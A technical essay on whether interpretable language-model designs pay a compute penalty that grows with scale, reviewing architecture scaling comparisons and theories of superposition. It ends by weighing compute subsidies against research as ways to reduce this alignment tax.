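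However, the module's share of each prediction, which is 87.6 percent in Steerling-8B, includes both named concepts and the unknown path, whose directions nobody has labelled. A model could score well by sending most of its computation through the unknown path without becoming much easier for a person to understand. To show that readability holds up as models grow, Guide Labs would need to report the named concepts' share separately at each model size.

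## What earlier comparisons of architectures found

Few researchers have measured how interpretable designs scale, but many have compared other architectures at several sizes. Their results give a rough idea of how often changing the architecture alters the scaling exponent, and which kinds of changes do so. Most changes seem to alter only the prefactor. The best-documented exception is the change from LSTMs to transformers.

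### LSTMs and transformers

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores what it retains in a fixed-length list of numbers. A transformer can access any earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both on web text to see how the gap between them changes with compute.

Their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and their LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, with 40 training tokens per parameter. For each architecture, they set the learning rates by testing eight values in short runs at each of eleven widths and fitting a curve through the best values. They then took the lowest loss at each level of compute from 10^16 operations upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the remainder. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

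In the formula for m, compute is therefore raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1 = 0.39, so the LSTM's penalty grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The two values of m that Gundlach and colleagues report fit this trend. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute at a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times at 2.5 nats.

The second reading is an extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 at about 8 × 10^17 operations, but the largest LSTM probably used only about 10^17. With that much compute, its reducible loss would be about 2.9 and m would be about 16. The runs themselves therefore support a doubling of m, from about 8 to about 16. The first reading is also uncertain, because it is 5.9 when taken from the training curves instead of the fits.

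Small errors in the exponents have large effects at higher compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, mostly because of the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent, with the losses at 10^16 operations held fixed, lowers the estimate to 485 or raises it to 35,860.

An older result suggests why the LSTM has the worse exponent. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on passages of 1,024 tokens and found that the LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers did but later tokens less well. Larger transformers also improved faster as they read further into a passage. Access to distant tokens therefore seems to become more valuable as models grow, and LSTMs of every size lack it.

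The newer experiment used passages of only 128 tokens, so it may understate the LSTM's disadvantage on long text. But training passed the LSTM's error signal back through only 32 tokens, which may have hurt the LSTM's performance.

### Changes that left the exponent almost unchanged

Gundlach and colleagues also trained a transformer with older versions of the activation function, normalisation, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern transformer, and they describe the difference between the two designs as scale-invariant. Taken literally, these exponents would still make m grow by 11 percent per tenfold increase in compute, or nearly double over six orders of magnitude, but such a small difference between the exponents could easily come from tuning.

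Multiplying the separately measured penalties for the four components gives a predicted m of 3.55 for the older transformer, but the measured value was 1.33. The penalties of two interpretability constraints therefore may not multiply when one model has both.

The training algorithm also made little difference to the exponent. Transformers trained with plain stochastic gradient descent scaled about as well as those trained with Adam, the usual choice, though they were less stable.

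Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape barely affects its loss. At a fixed number of parameters, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly, and models of different depths followed a single trend as they grew. But a small difference in loss can correspond to a noticeable difference in compute. One very wide six-layer model came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model, and with the paper's exponent of 0.05, a 3 percent higher loss corresponds to an m of about 1.8.

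In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues made the broadest early claim that architecture doesn't affect the exponent. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on growing portions of large datasets. For each portion, they searched for the best model size and often re-tuned the learning rate and batch size. Exponents differed between tasks, from about 0.07 to 0.35, but better architectures for the same task lowered the error without changing the exponent.

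This exponent describes how error falls with the amount of training data, but the compute exponent also depends on how well a design uses extra parameters. Suppose a baseline has the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and a constrained model has the same data exponent but only 0.25 for parameters. The compute exponents are then 0.154 for the baseline and 0.132 for the constrained model, and m grows by about 45 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. An experiment that varied only the amount of data could miss this difference.

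### Ten architectures and one training recipe

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared the ordinary transformer with ten alternatives. The researchers trained about 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line to each architecture's performance against its number of operations. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54. They concluded that architectures scale differently and that the best design at one size may not be the best at another.

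Those slopes aren't scaling exponents. A design that already has a low loss at small sizes has less room to improve, so its line can be flatter even if it needs less compute throughout. The published losses allow a better comparison. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so training compute should be roughly proportional to the operations in one forward pass. Interpolating between the ordinary transformers then gives m for each alternative at four of the paper's sizes:

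| Architecture | Reported slope | m, small | m, base | m, large | m, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated feedforward layers | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Switch (mixture of experts) | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.32 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 0.32 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Performer | 0.25 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 13 | not trained |

The penalty grows steadily for two designs, lightweight convolutions and the Performer. Lightweight convolutions let each token draw only on its neighbours. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The Performer's m rises from 2.7 to 13 while the compute of the matching transformer only doubles. A slightly worse exponent would not produce such a steep rise. It looks more like a plateau, caused by either a higher floor or a failure in training.

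The MLP-Mixer, which mixes tokens with fixed learned weights, has the same reported slope as the convolutions but no steady trend in m. Gated feedforward layers, a small change to the ordinary transformer, have a roughly constant m at every size except the largest.

Two models with the same loss also differed in ability. The largest convolutional model and the base transformer both had a loss of 1.75 nats, but the convolutional model scored 64.1 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the transformer scored 74.0. An interpretable model could also match a standard model's loss and do worse on tasks, so a study of m should include some downstream tasks.

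The Switch transformer shows how misleading the slopes can be. It is a mixture of experts, meaning it sends each token through only one of many sub-networks. It has the second-lowest slope, but its compute advantage grew from about 1.2 times at the smallest size to about 1.9 times at the fourth. The advantage disappeared only in the largest model, which Tay and colleagues warn they scaled badly.

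Mixture-of-experts models may therefore have an advantage that grows with scale, but the evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and settled on a constant advantage of at most a factor of 2. They add that newer recipes, which use more and finer-grained experts as models grow, might have an advantage that depends on scale, but they didn't test any. If those recipes do have a better exponent, part of the reason would be that the design changes with model size. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that improved faster with compute when its middle layers ran twice. That model also differed from its baseline in width, number of experts and attention, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

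### Newer recurrent and linear-attention models

Since about 2023, researchers have revived recurrent designs because attention takes a lot of compute on long texts. The widest comparison is *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which compares the Transformer with the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. Some of the researchers also developed the xLSTM. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 operations. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every amount of compute.

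At 22 training tokens per parameter, the results are compatible with a fixed multiple, although the fitted exponents were 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. The difference implies that the xLSTM's advantage slowly shrinks, but Beck and colleagues fitted these lines without a floor, which causes the same distortion as in the Guide Labs fits. If the floor were 1.9 nats and the transformer's loss 2.7, an xLSTM with the same true exponent and a loss 0.07 nats lower would produce this gap between the fitted exponents.

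Much of that multiple comes from the xLSTM using fewer operations per token. The best models of both kinds fall close to a single line relating loss to model size, but at a context length of 8,192 tokens, the same amount of compute trains a larger xLSTM than transformer. This advantage grows with context length because attention takes up a growing share of the transformer's compute. If developers lengthened the context as they scaled up, m would change even if the exponents at any fixed length were equal.

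*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares three designs: an ordinary transformer, a recurrent model built from Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid in which every fourth layer uses attention. Each was trained at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of text per size. The paper could not statistically distinguish their exponents. It then fixed both exponents at 0.22 for all three designs and found that the hybrid's coefficient on data was 12 percent lower than the transformer's. If the floors are equal, that fit implies the transformer needs about twice the hybrid's compute at every scale.

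With the exponents free to vary, the same paper projects that the hybrid's advantage grows with scale. This growth must come from a lower fitted loss floor for the hybrid, because the fit implies compute exponents of 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.115 for the transformer, which alone would make the advantage shrink. The data don't reliably show that the floors differ. At 10^22 operations, the projected difference in loss is 0.042 nats in the hybrid's favour, with an interval from 0.14 in its favour to 0.06 against it.

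Models using Mamba2, a different recurrent layer, did less well in *Olmo Hybrid*. A pure Mamba2 model was worse than the transformer at most sizes, particularly the larger ones. A Mamba2 hybrid beat the transformer at most sizes but did worse at 1 billion parameters. A worse scaling exponent would produce this pattern, but a single reversal at the largest size is weak evidence.

*What Matters in Linearizing Language Models* (2025) found a similar split among eight designs trained to imitate a transformer. At 140 million parameters, simple linear attention performed about 14 percent worse than designs that can control what they keep in memory. At 1.7 billion, the gap was about 20 percent. These are gaps in performance, so they don't translate directly into m.

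Restricting attention can also help. In *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), a model with a restricted form of attention had a training exponent 1.39 times as large as one without it. This fit had no floor either, and the models recommended items rather than predicting text.

### Could poor tuning explain a worse exponent?

Researchers usually find good settings on small models and carry them over to large ones. If those settings suit the unfamiliar architecture less well as it grows, its curve will flatten and its exponent will look worse. Badly tuned small models cause the opposite error, discussed earlier, by making the curve too steep.

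A small effect from poor settings could explain the LSTM's smaller scaling exponent. The LSTM fit covers only about a tenfold increase in compute, over which the fitted reducible loss fell to 86 percent of its starting value. With the transformer's exponent, it would have fallen to 81 percent. Poor settings could account for the whole difference if they raised the reducible loss of the largest LSTMs by 6 percent more than that of the smallest, or about 0.17 nats. In one of the paper's own tests, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had a larger effect, lowering a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats.

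Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered settings could narrow the gap or even change the scaling relationship. Their transformer exponent agrees with another group's range of 0.092 to 0.106, but they found very little work on LSTM scaling to compare their LSTM exponent with. Their two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size and had a lower exponent. They also cite an earlier study of speech models that found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs. The LSTM's exponent is therefore probably worse than the transformer's, but its exact value is uncertain.

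It also matters which architecture the training recipe was developed for. Tay and colleagues used a transformer recipe and found that the ordinary transformer had the best slope, while Beck and colleagues used an xLSTM recipe and found that the xLSTM did better. Beck and colleagues re-tuned the learning rate at selected sizes but judged that full tuning at every size would take too much compute. *Olmo Hybrid* is more persuasive here because its hybrid beat the transformer while using the same optimiser settings and a configuration based on an existing transformer.

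### Which restrictions resemble an interpretability constraint

The comparisons differ greatly in how much they can tell us about exponents:

| Comparison | Range of compute, in orders of magnitude | Tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | About 1 | Learning rates searched for both | LSTM's exponent clearly worse |
| Performer, convolutions and transformer (Tay and colleagues) | 1.7 | One recipe for all | Penalty grew with size |
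| xLSTM and transformer (Beck and colleagues) | 4.5 | xLSTM's recipe, partly re-tuned | Exponents nearly equal |
| Hybrid and transformer (*Olmo Hybrid*) | About 3.6 | Same settings for both | No detectable difference |
| Several designs per task (Hestness and colleagues) | 2 to 3, in data only | Re-tuned at most sizes | Data exponents equal |

The evidence for equal exponents covers wider ranges of scale, but its sample of designs is biased. Developers rarely spend 10^22 operations on a design that falls behind at small sizes, so the most thoroughly tested designs are those that already looked competitive. Most were also designed to improve performance or save compute. An interpretability constraint gives up performance for another purpose, so it is probably more likely to worsen the exponent than this record suggests.

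LSTMs, Performers and lightweight convolutions, the designs whose penalty grew, all limit how information from one token can reach another. Changing the activation function, the normalisation or the shape of the network doesn't impose such a limit, and it mostly changed the prefactor. But the xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet also compress the past into a fixed-size memory, and they kept up with transformers over the ranges tested, so a fixed-size memory is not enough by itself to worsen the exponent. The exponent seems to depend on whether the restriction removes something that larger models would increasingly use.

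That also depends on the data. Convolutional networks fell behind on web text, but Wang describes experiments with artificial languages in which they scaled faster than transformers. Those languages had a hierarchical structure that suited the networks' local connections. The force-field models with built-in symmetries are a similar case.

By this standard, the Guide Labs concept module resembles the changes that affect only the prefactor, because information can bypass it. Weight-sparse transformers are closer to the LSTM, especially if each neuron keeps a fixed number of connections as the network widens, because the restriction then removes a growing share of the routes information could take. The ParityTransformer falls between the two, because only its feedforward layers are restricted. The limit of 48 directions per token in those layers could matter more if larger models need to represent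 more features at once.

Researchers could test this idea without a full scaling study. Kaplan and colleagues located the LSTM's weakness by measuring loss separately at each position in the passage. Researchers could similarly group held-out tokens by how many features an ordinary model uses to predict them, then compute the sparse model's m for each group at two sizes. If m rises with size mainly for the tokens that need many features, and those tokens account for a growing share of the remaining loss, the constraint is probably worsening the exponent.

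## What theory predicts about constraints and exponents

Few experiments on interpretable models cover a wide enough range of compute to determine a scaling exponent, so it helps to consider theories of what sets it. Some attribute the exponent to the statistics of the text, and others to mechanisms that nearly all language models share, such as superposition, which several interpretable designs try to remove.

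### Exponents fixed by shared mechanisms

Liu and Gore derive their compute exponent of one sixth from three sources of error:

- Training time. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax. When the right answer is concentrated on a few tokens, the training signal fades as the model approaches it, and the error falls as time^(−1/3). Models mostly see each text once, so the amount of text, D, can stand in for time.
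- Width, w, the number of dimensions in which the model represents each token. Features outnumber dimensions, so they overlap, and the resulting error falls as 1/w.
- Depth, ℓ, the number of layers. Most layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so the error falls as 1/ℓ.

Adding these to the irreducible loss gives

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_w/w + c_ℓ/ℓ

Training compute C is proportional to the amount of training text D times the number of parameters. A transformer of width w and depth ℓ has about 12·w²·ℓ parameters, so C is proportional to D·w²·ℓ. On the compute-optimal frontier, the errors from limited text, width and depth all shrink at the same rate. If each falls as C^(−b), then D must grow as C^(3b), and w and ℓ must each grow as C^b. The product D·w²·ℓ then grows as C^(3b + 2b + b), or C^(6b). Since this product must grow in proportion to C, b is 1/6.

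In this theory, architecture affects only the coefficients c_D, c_w and c_ℓ. It follows algebraically that a constraint would make m equal to 2 at every scale if it doubled c_ℓ, 4 if it doubled c_w, and 8 if it doubled c_D.

The evidence is best for training time. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary in fits to four of the Pythia language models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for width and depth is weaker because the Pythia models span a limited range of sizes, though fits to the Chinchilla models also agree with the formula. The corrected Chinchilla law gives a compute exponent of 0.177, close to one sixth, but Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 from small transformers. Very different exponents can fit the same runs, so a good fit with fixed exponents is only modest support.

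Scaling exponents stay the same only if the mechanisms that produce them do. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts and looped models to keep the same exponents if those mechanisms are unchanged. A constraint that stops features from overlapping removes the mechanism behind the 1/w term, so their argument for a fixed multiple doesn't cover such a constraint.

### Exponents set by the text

The more common explanation is that loss follows a power law because the text itself follows one. If some skills are useful far more often than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first, the remaining loss comes from the many rarely useful skills it hasn't learned. The exponent is determined by how quickly usefulness falls from the most useful skills to the least.

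Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for training data from two measurements of the text itself:

1. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart weakens as n^(−β).
2. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can only learn from correlations stronger than the noise, so it can use about P^(1/(2β)) tokens of context.
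3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ).
4. Substituting the usable context for n gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of generated children's stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Small transformers trained on each collection had loss curves consistent with these predictions.

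Architecture doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects whether one assumption holds: that the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail this condition and have much worse exponents. They suggest that many deep architectures may meet it, and those that do would share an exponent and differ only in their prefactors.

An interpretability constraint would therefore worsen the exponent if it slowed this learning enough to make it the bottleneck. Cagnetta and colleagues checked an ordinary transformer for this bottleneck by measuring its loss separately at each context length up to 12 tokens. At every length, the reducible loss fell faster than the formula's overall rate. Nobody seems to have repeated this check on a weight-sparse model, although it needs only training runs with different amounts of text.

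The theory assumes a model large enough that data is the only limit, so it doesn't predict how a constraint changes the benefit of extra width. The experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens of usable context.

Its predicted exponents are well below one third. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages of training. Early on, predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponent depends on the text. Later, predictions become sharply peaked and the exponent approaches one third. If so, small interpretable models may have early-stage exponents, which would be a poor guide to how larger models scale.

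### A restriction that doubles the exponent

A restriction can improve the exponent, as in the artificial languages mentioned earlier, on which convolutional networks scaled faster than transformers. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) generated 16-token sentences from a tree in which a hidden symbol expands into two others, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels. The networks had to predict the last token.

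In one version, each level had 16 possible symbols, and each hidden symbol could expand in four ways. Theory predicts that the reducible loss falls as a power law in training steps, with an exponent of 0.5 for a transformer and 1 for a convolutional network whose layers match the tree. The measured curves agreed with both predictions.

The difference comes from weight sharing. To infer the hidden symbols, a network must detect that different pairs of tokens have the same statistical relationship with the last token. These relationships weaken with distance in the tree. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so once it has learned an expansion near the end of the sentence, it can recognise it everywhere. It can then use relationships with the hidden symbols, which are closer in the tree and so easier to detect. According to the theory, the transformer needs the same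 amount of data as the convolutional network to learn the first level of hidden symbols, 4 times as much for the second and 16 times as much for the third.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Cagnetta and colleagues changed the transformer's training algorithm, its curve shifted by a constant factor but kept the same exponent. When they removed weight sharing from the convolutional network but kept its local connections, the later part of its curve looked like the transformer's, so local connections alone were not enough to produce the convolutional network's original curve.

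Weight sparsity limits a network's connections but doesn't make it reuse what it learns, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit. The result may not carry over to real text, because the convolutional network's layers matched the tree exactly and natural language has no such fixed structure.

### Width with and without superposition

The theory most relevant to interpretability is the toy model of Liu and colleagues. A small network is trained to compress a long list of features into w dimensions and then reconstruct the list. The i-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α makes rare features rarer. This α is a property of the data and is unrelated to the α in the Chinchilla law. Liu and colleagues controlled how much superposition the network used by changing a training setting that shrinks or grows the weights.

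Without superposition, each dimension holds one feature. The network keeps the w most common features and loses the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the lost features:

loss ∝ ∫ i^(−α) di from w to infinity = w^(−(α−1)) / (α−1), for α above 1

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, but their directions overlap. An active feature causes an error in each of the others, and the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap. Directions spread evenly through w dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/w, so

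loss ∝ 1/w

If α is 1.2, the exponent is 0.2 without superposition and 1 with it. Each halving of the loss then takes 2^(1/0.2) = 32 times the width without superposition, but only twice the width with it.

The 1/w rule fails when α is large. Only about w²/2 directions can be nearly perpendicular to each other, and the rarer features beyond that number overlap more. In simulations, the exponent with superposition was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α−1), which is always at least twice the exponent without superposition.

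Allowing a little superposition lowers the loss but doesn't change the exponent. If a constraint lets each dimension hold up to ten features, and we ignore interference between them, the network keeps 10w features. With α = 1.2, its loss is then 37 percent lower at every width, but the exponent is still 0.2. The exponent would improve only if the number of features per dimension grew with width, which would probably make larger models harder to read.

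### From width to compute

To see what this means for m, replace the 1/w term in Liu and Gore's formula with 1/w^a. On the frontier, width now has to grow as C^(b/a), so the same calculation gives

b = 1/(4 + 2/a)

This is one sixth when a = 1 and one fourteenth when a = 0.2. In the second case, m grows about 21-fold for every tenfold increase in the baseline's compute, much faster than any measured penalty for an interpretable design has grown.

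This calculation assumes dense layers, in which doubling the width quadruples the number of weights. If each neuron has a fixed number of connections, doubling the width only doubles the number of nonzero weights. If compute grows in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, the exponent becomes 1/(4 + 1/a). The table shows how much m grows with each tenfold increase in the baseline's compute if the baseline uses strong superposition and the constrained model uses none.

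| α | Constrained model has dense layers | Constrained model has a fixed number of connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | ×21 | ×3.2 |
| 1.3 | ×6.0 | ×1.7 |
| 1.5 | ×2.2 | ×1 |
| 2.0 | ×1.6 | ×1 |

When α is 1.5 or more, sparse connections remove the divergence completely. A dense network with superposition can store about w² features well using about w² weights. The sparse network stores w features using a number of weights proportional to w, so both store the same number of features per weight, up to a constant factor.

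These figures are rough. They assume that sparsity doesn't change the exponents for text and depth, and that training can skip the zero weights, which current methods can't fully do.

### Computing with overlapping features

The toy model only stores features and reads them back, but a language model also has to compute new ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove limits for networks that compute logical combinations of features, such as whether a text is in French and mentions a dog. They assume only a few features are active at once.

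Storing F features in superposition can take as few as about log F dimensions. Computing F new features takes about √F neurons and F parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a million new features would take roughly a thousand neurons and a million parameters.

A network with one neuron per feature would need a million neurons, a thousand times as many. But each neuron needs only two incoming connections to combine two features, so two million nonzero weights would be enough. If each neuron instead had a million inputs, the layer would have 10^12 weights, and this disadvantage would grow in proportion to F. The penalty for avoiding superposition may therefore depend mostly on whether the hardware and training method can take advantage of sparse connections.

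*Circuits in superposition*, a post about work at Apollo Research, reaches a similar conclusion for larger units of computation. The number of small networks that can fit inside a large one depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how neurons can share this work. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. For any two features, the average output of the neurons connected to both shows whether both are active. Other features sometimes trigger these neurons, but rarely enough that the average stays accurate. Computing every pair among F features this way takes at most about F^(2/3) neurons, again ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about F²/2 if each pair has its own neuron.

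It is unclear how much of this applies to real models, because the results are for yes-or-no features and very large networks, and they ignore factors that can be enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that one such factor, in a related bound by Hänni and colleagues, is about 25 billion for a million features. They also note that Adler and Shavit's lower limit applies to an architecture that must be able to learn any task in a large family, so a network built for one task may need less.

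Training may not find these solutions either. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a network with 50 neurons was trained to apply a simple nonlinear function to 100 features. With squared error as the loss, it applied the function to half of the features and ignored the rest. It spread its neurons across all the features only when the loss penalised large errors more heavily. If ordinary language models do little computation in superposition, forbidding it would require less extra compute than the theory suggests.

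Another experiment in the same survey supports counting weights instead of neurons. Researchers split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On logical tasks, the neurons became easier to interpret and accuracy improved. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found when they widened their sparse transformers.

### Which designs remove superposition

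The toy model has no transformer layers, and its link to real language models is limited. Liu and colleagues examined the output layer, treating each token as a feature. Squared overlaps between the tokens' directions fell roughly as 1/w, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as w^(−0.91). As Shi and colleagues point out, this analysis didn't measure the intermediate layers, where most of the computation happens.

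Token frequencies also have an α close to 1, where the formula for a network without superposition does not hold. At exactly 1, the loss falls only logarithmically. With 50,000 tokens, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would lower the loss by 18 percent. But at 50,000 dimensions, every token would have its own dimension and the loss would reach zero. The penalty for avoiding superposition can therefore grow forever only if larger models keep representing new features. Nobody knows whether they do, or what α is for more abstract features.

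The interpretable designs also differ in how much superposition they remove:

- The Guide Labs concept module leaves the layers below it free to use superposition, so Liu and Gore's theory would predict a fixed multiple.
- The wide sparse layers of Korznikov and colleagues still communicate through a much narrower set of channels, where features can overlap.
- The ParityTransformer keeps superposition but makes it readable, because researchers know all of its overlapping directions in advance. Interference can therefore still shrink as the model widens.
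- Weight-sparse transformers come closest to giving each feature its own neuron, so the toy model's warning applies most directly to them.

If the ParityTransformer's approach works at larger scales, models may not have to give up superposition to be interpretable, and the toy model's worst predictions would not apply.

### A test that varies only width

The most useful measurement would be the width exponent, a, of a constrained family. Researchers could train the same design at three widths, each four times the last, with the same depth, text and level of interpretability. Subtracting each loss from the one before cancels everything in Liu and Gore's formula except the width term, including E, the term that makes most other estimates of exponents uncertain. The first drop in loss divided by the second is then 4^a, which is 4 if a is 1 and about 1.3 if a is 0.2.

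Suppose the width term starts at a third of a nat, its share of a 1-nat reducible loss on Liu and Gore's frontier. The two drops are then 0.25 and 0.06 nats with a = 1, and 0.08 and 0.06 nats with a = 0.2. If each run has a random error of 0.01 nats, the result with a = 0.2 would be about 2.5 standard errors away from the ratio of 4 expected with a = 1, so repeating each run a few times should be enough to distinguish them. Very small models should be avoided, since Liu and Gore had to leave the 70- and 160-million-parameter Pythia models out of their width fit.

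Interpretable models also let researchers predict the exponent a before looking at the losses. They can measure how often each readable feature is active, which gives α, and count how many features the model represents at each width. If that count grows only in proportion to width, the toy model predicts a = α − 1. If a is close to 1 anyway, the toy model is wrong about what superposition contributes. Wang proposes a similar standard for comparing any two architectures, in which measurements of what each has learned must predict losses not used in the fit.

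Testing the theory based on text statistics requires varying the amount of text instead, on at least two collections with different values of γ/(2β). The theories then make different predictions:

| Theory | Width exponent of the constrained family | Exponent for the amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanisms | About 1, as in the baseline | About 1/3 on both collections |
| Text statistics | No prediction | γ/(2β), so it differs between collections but not between families |
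| Toy model without superposition | α − 1 | No prediction |

These experiments would reveal a severe divergence but could miss a mild one. For example, a width exponent of 0.8 gives a ratio of about 3 instead of 4, which is hard to detect with a few runs. In a dense model, that exponent would still make m about three times as large after compute grows by another factor of a million.

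## Whether a subsidy can close the gap

A funder who knows m can spend money in three ways. A compute subsidy pays for the extra training. Efficiency research lowers m at today's scale. Exponent research is the search for a design that improves faster with compute, so that m stops rising. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* attributes a related distinction to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who separates paying the extra cost of making AI safe from reducing that cost. A compute subsidy pays the cost, while both kinds of research are meant to reduce it.

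How far the money goes depends on how fast ordinary training runs grow. If the baseline's compute grows by a factor g each year, a diverging m grows each year by

g^(b/b' − 1)

With b = 0.15 and b' = 0.12, the power is 0.25. If compute grew fourfold a year, m would rise by a factor of 1.41 a year, from 5 to about 28 in five years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, m would rise by a factor of 1.50 a year and reach about 37 after five years. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, so m could be between 28 and 47 by then.

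### Buying the extra compute

Suppose an ordinary training run costs $10 million this year and m is 5. An equally good constrained run costs $50 million, and the funder pays the $40 million difference. This payment doesn't change m, so the whole gap returns when the funding ends.

Keeping up with later models soon becomes very expensive, even if m is fixed. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the ordinary run costs $5.3 billion after five years. The subsidy is then $21 billion if m stays fixed, or about $190 billion if m has risen to 37. For comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

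So a compute subsidy is better suited to a single demonstration than to permanent parity. One large constrained run can show buyers what the design can do and let researchers measure m at a scale they couldn't otherwise reach.

### Research that lowers m

Suppose instead that the funder pays for research that divides m by 1.4 every year. A fixed penalty of 8 would fall to 1.5 in about five years. The same research would merely hold the diverging penalty steady if compute grew fourfold a year. At fivefold growth, m would rise from 8 to about 11 over the same five years.

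Research that divides m by r each year makes progress only if g is below

r^(1/(b/b' − 1))

For r = 1.4 and a power of 0.25, that is 1.4^4, or about 3.8. The answer is very sensitive to the exponent, as the table shows for a baseline with b = 0.15.

| Constrained exponent b' | Yearly growth in m, compute growing 5× | Yearly growth in m, compute growing 2.5× | Years until a tenfold cut in m is used up, at 5× |
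|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | none | none | never |
| 0.14 | 1.12× | 1.07× | 20 |
| 0.13 | 1.28× | 1.15× | 9.3 |
| 0.12 | 1.50× | 1.26× | 5.7 |
| 0.10 | 2.24× | 1.58× | 2.9 |

The rate of 1.4 is an assumption, and research might not sustain it for long. The best precedent is the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the improvements they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and that all the improvements with a constant effect together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. If constrained designs have a similar stock of easy gains, a tenfold cut would be more than enough to remove a fixed penalty of 8, but with b' = 0.12 it would offset less than six years of growth in the penalty.

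The gains also have to be specific to the constrained design. A better optimiser or a cleaner dataset that helps both families equally improves interpretable models but does not change m. Reducing inefficiencies specific to sparse training, such as neurons that stop responding or the need to check every zero weight, would lower m.

By a standard economic argument, private companies will do too little of this work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of AI liability, makes this argument about safety research in general. Exploratory research has large upfront costs, and much of the benefit goes to others, who can copy the results. The paper treats this as the usual rationale for public research grants. A trick that halves m is easy to copy once published and helps every later model, while an extra $40 million of training compute produces only one model.

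### Research that changes the exponent

Research on improving the exponent is risky because nobody knows in advance which idea will work, or whether any will. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the best-documented improvement in the exponent, already gave a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

A partial success would also help. If b' rose from 0.12 to 0.13, the penalty would still diverge, but m would grow by a factor of 1.28 a year instead of 1.50. Efficiency research that yields gains of a factor of 1.4 a year would then outpace that growth, so the funder may want to support both kinds of research.

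It would be hard to tell whether such a grant had succeeded, because a four-slice experiment could miss an improvement of 0.01 in the exponent, and loosening the constraint can also flatten m. Any grant for a better exponent should therefore pay for the interpretability measurements and a held-out pair of large runs as well as the new design.

### When temporary support is enough

Economists have studied a similar problem in clean energy. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that produces goods from a clean input and a dirty one. Scientists choose which of the two to improve, and they build on earlier work in the same sector:

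A_next = (1 + γηs) · A_now

Here A is a sector's productivity, s is the share of scientists who work on that sector's technology, and γη is the rate of progress if all of them do. The dirty sector starts ahead. If the two inputs are substitutes, its lead makes research there more profitable, so without intervention every scientist works on dirty technology and the lead grows.

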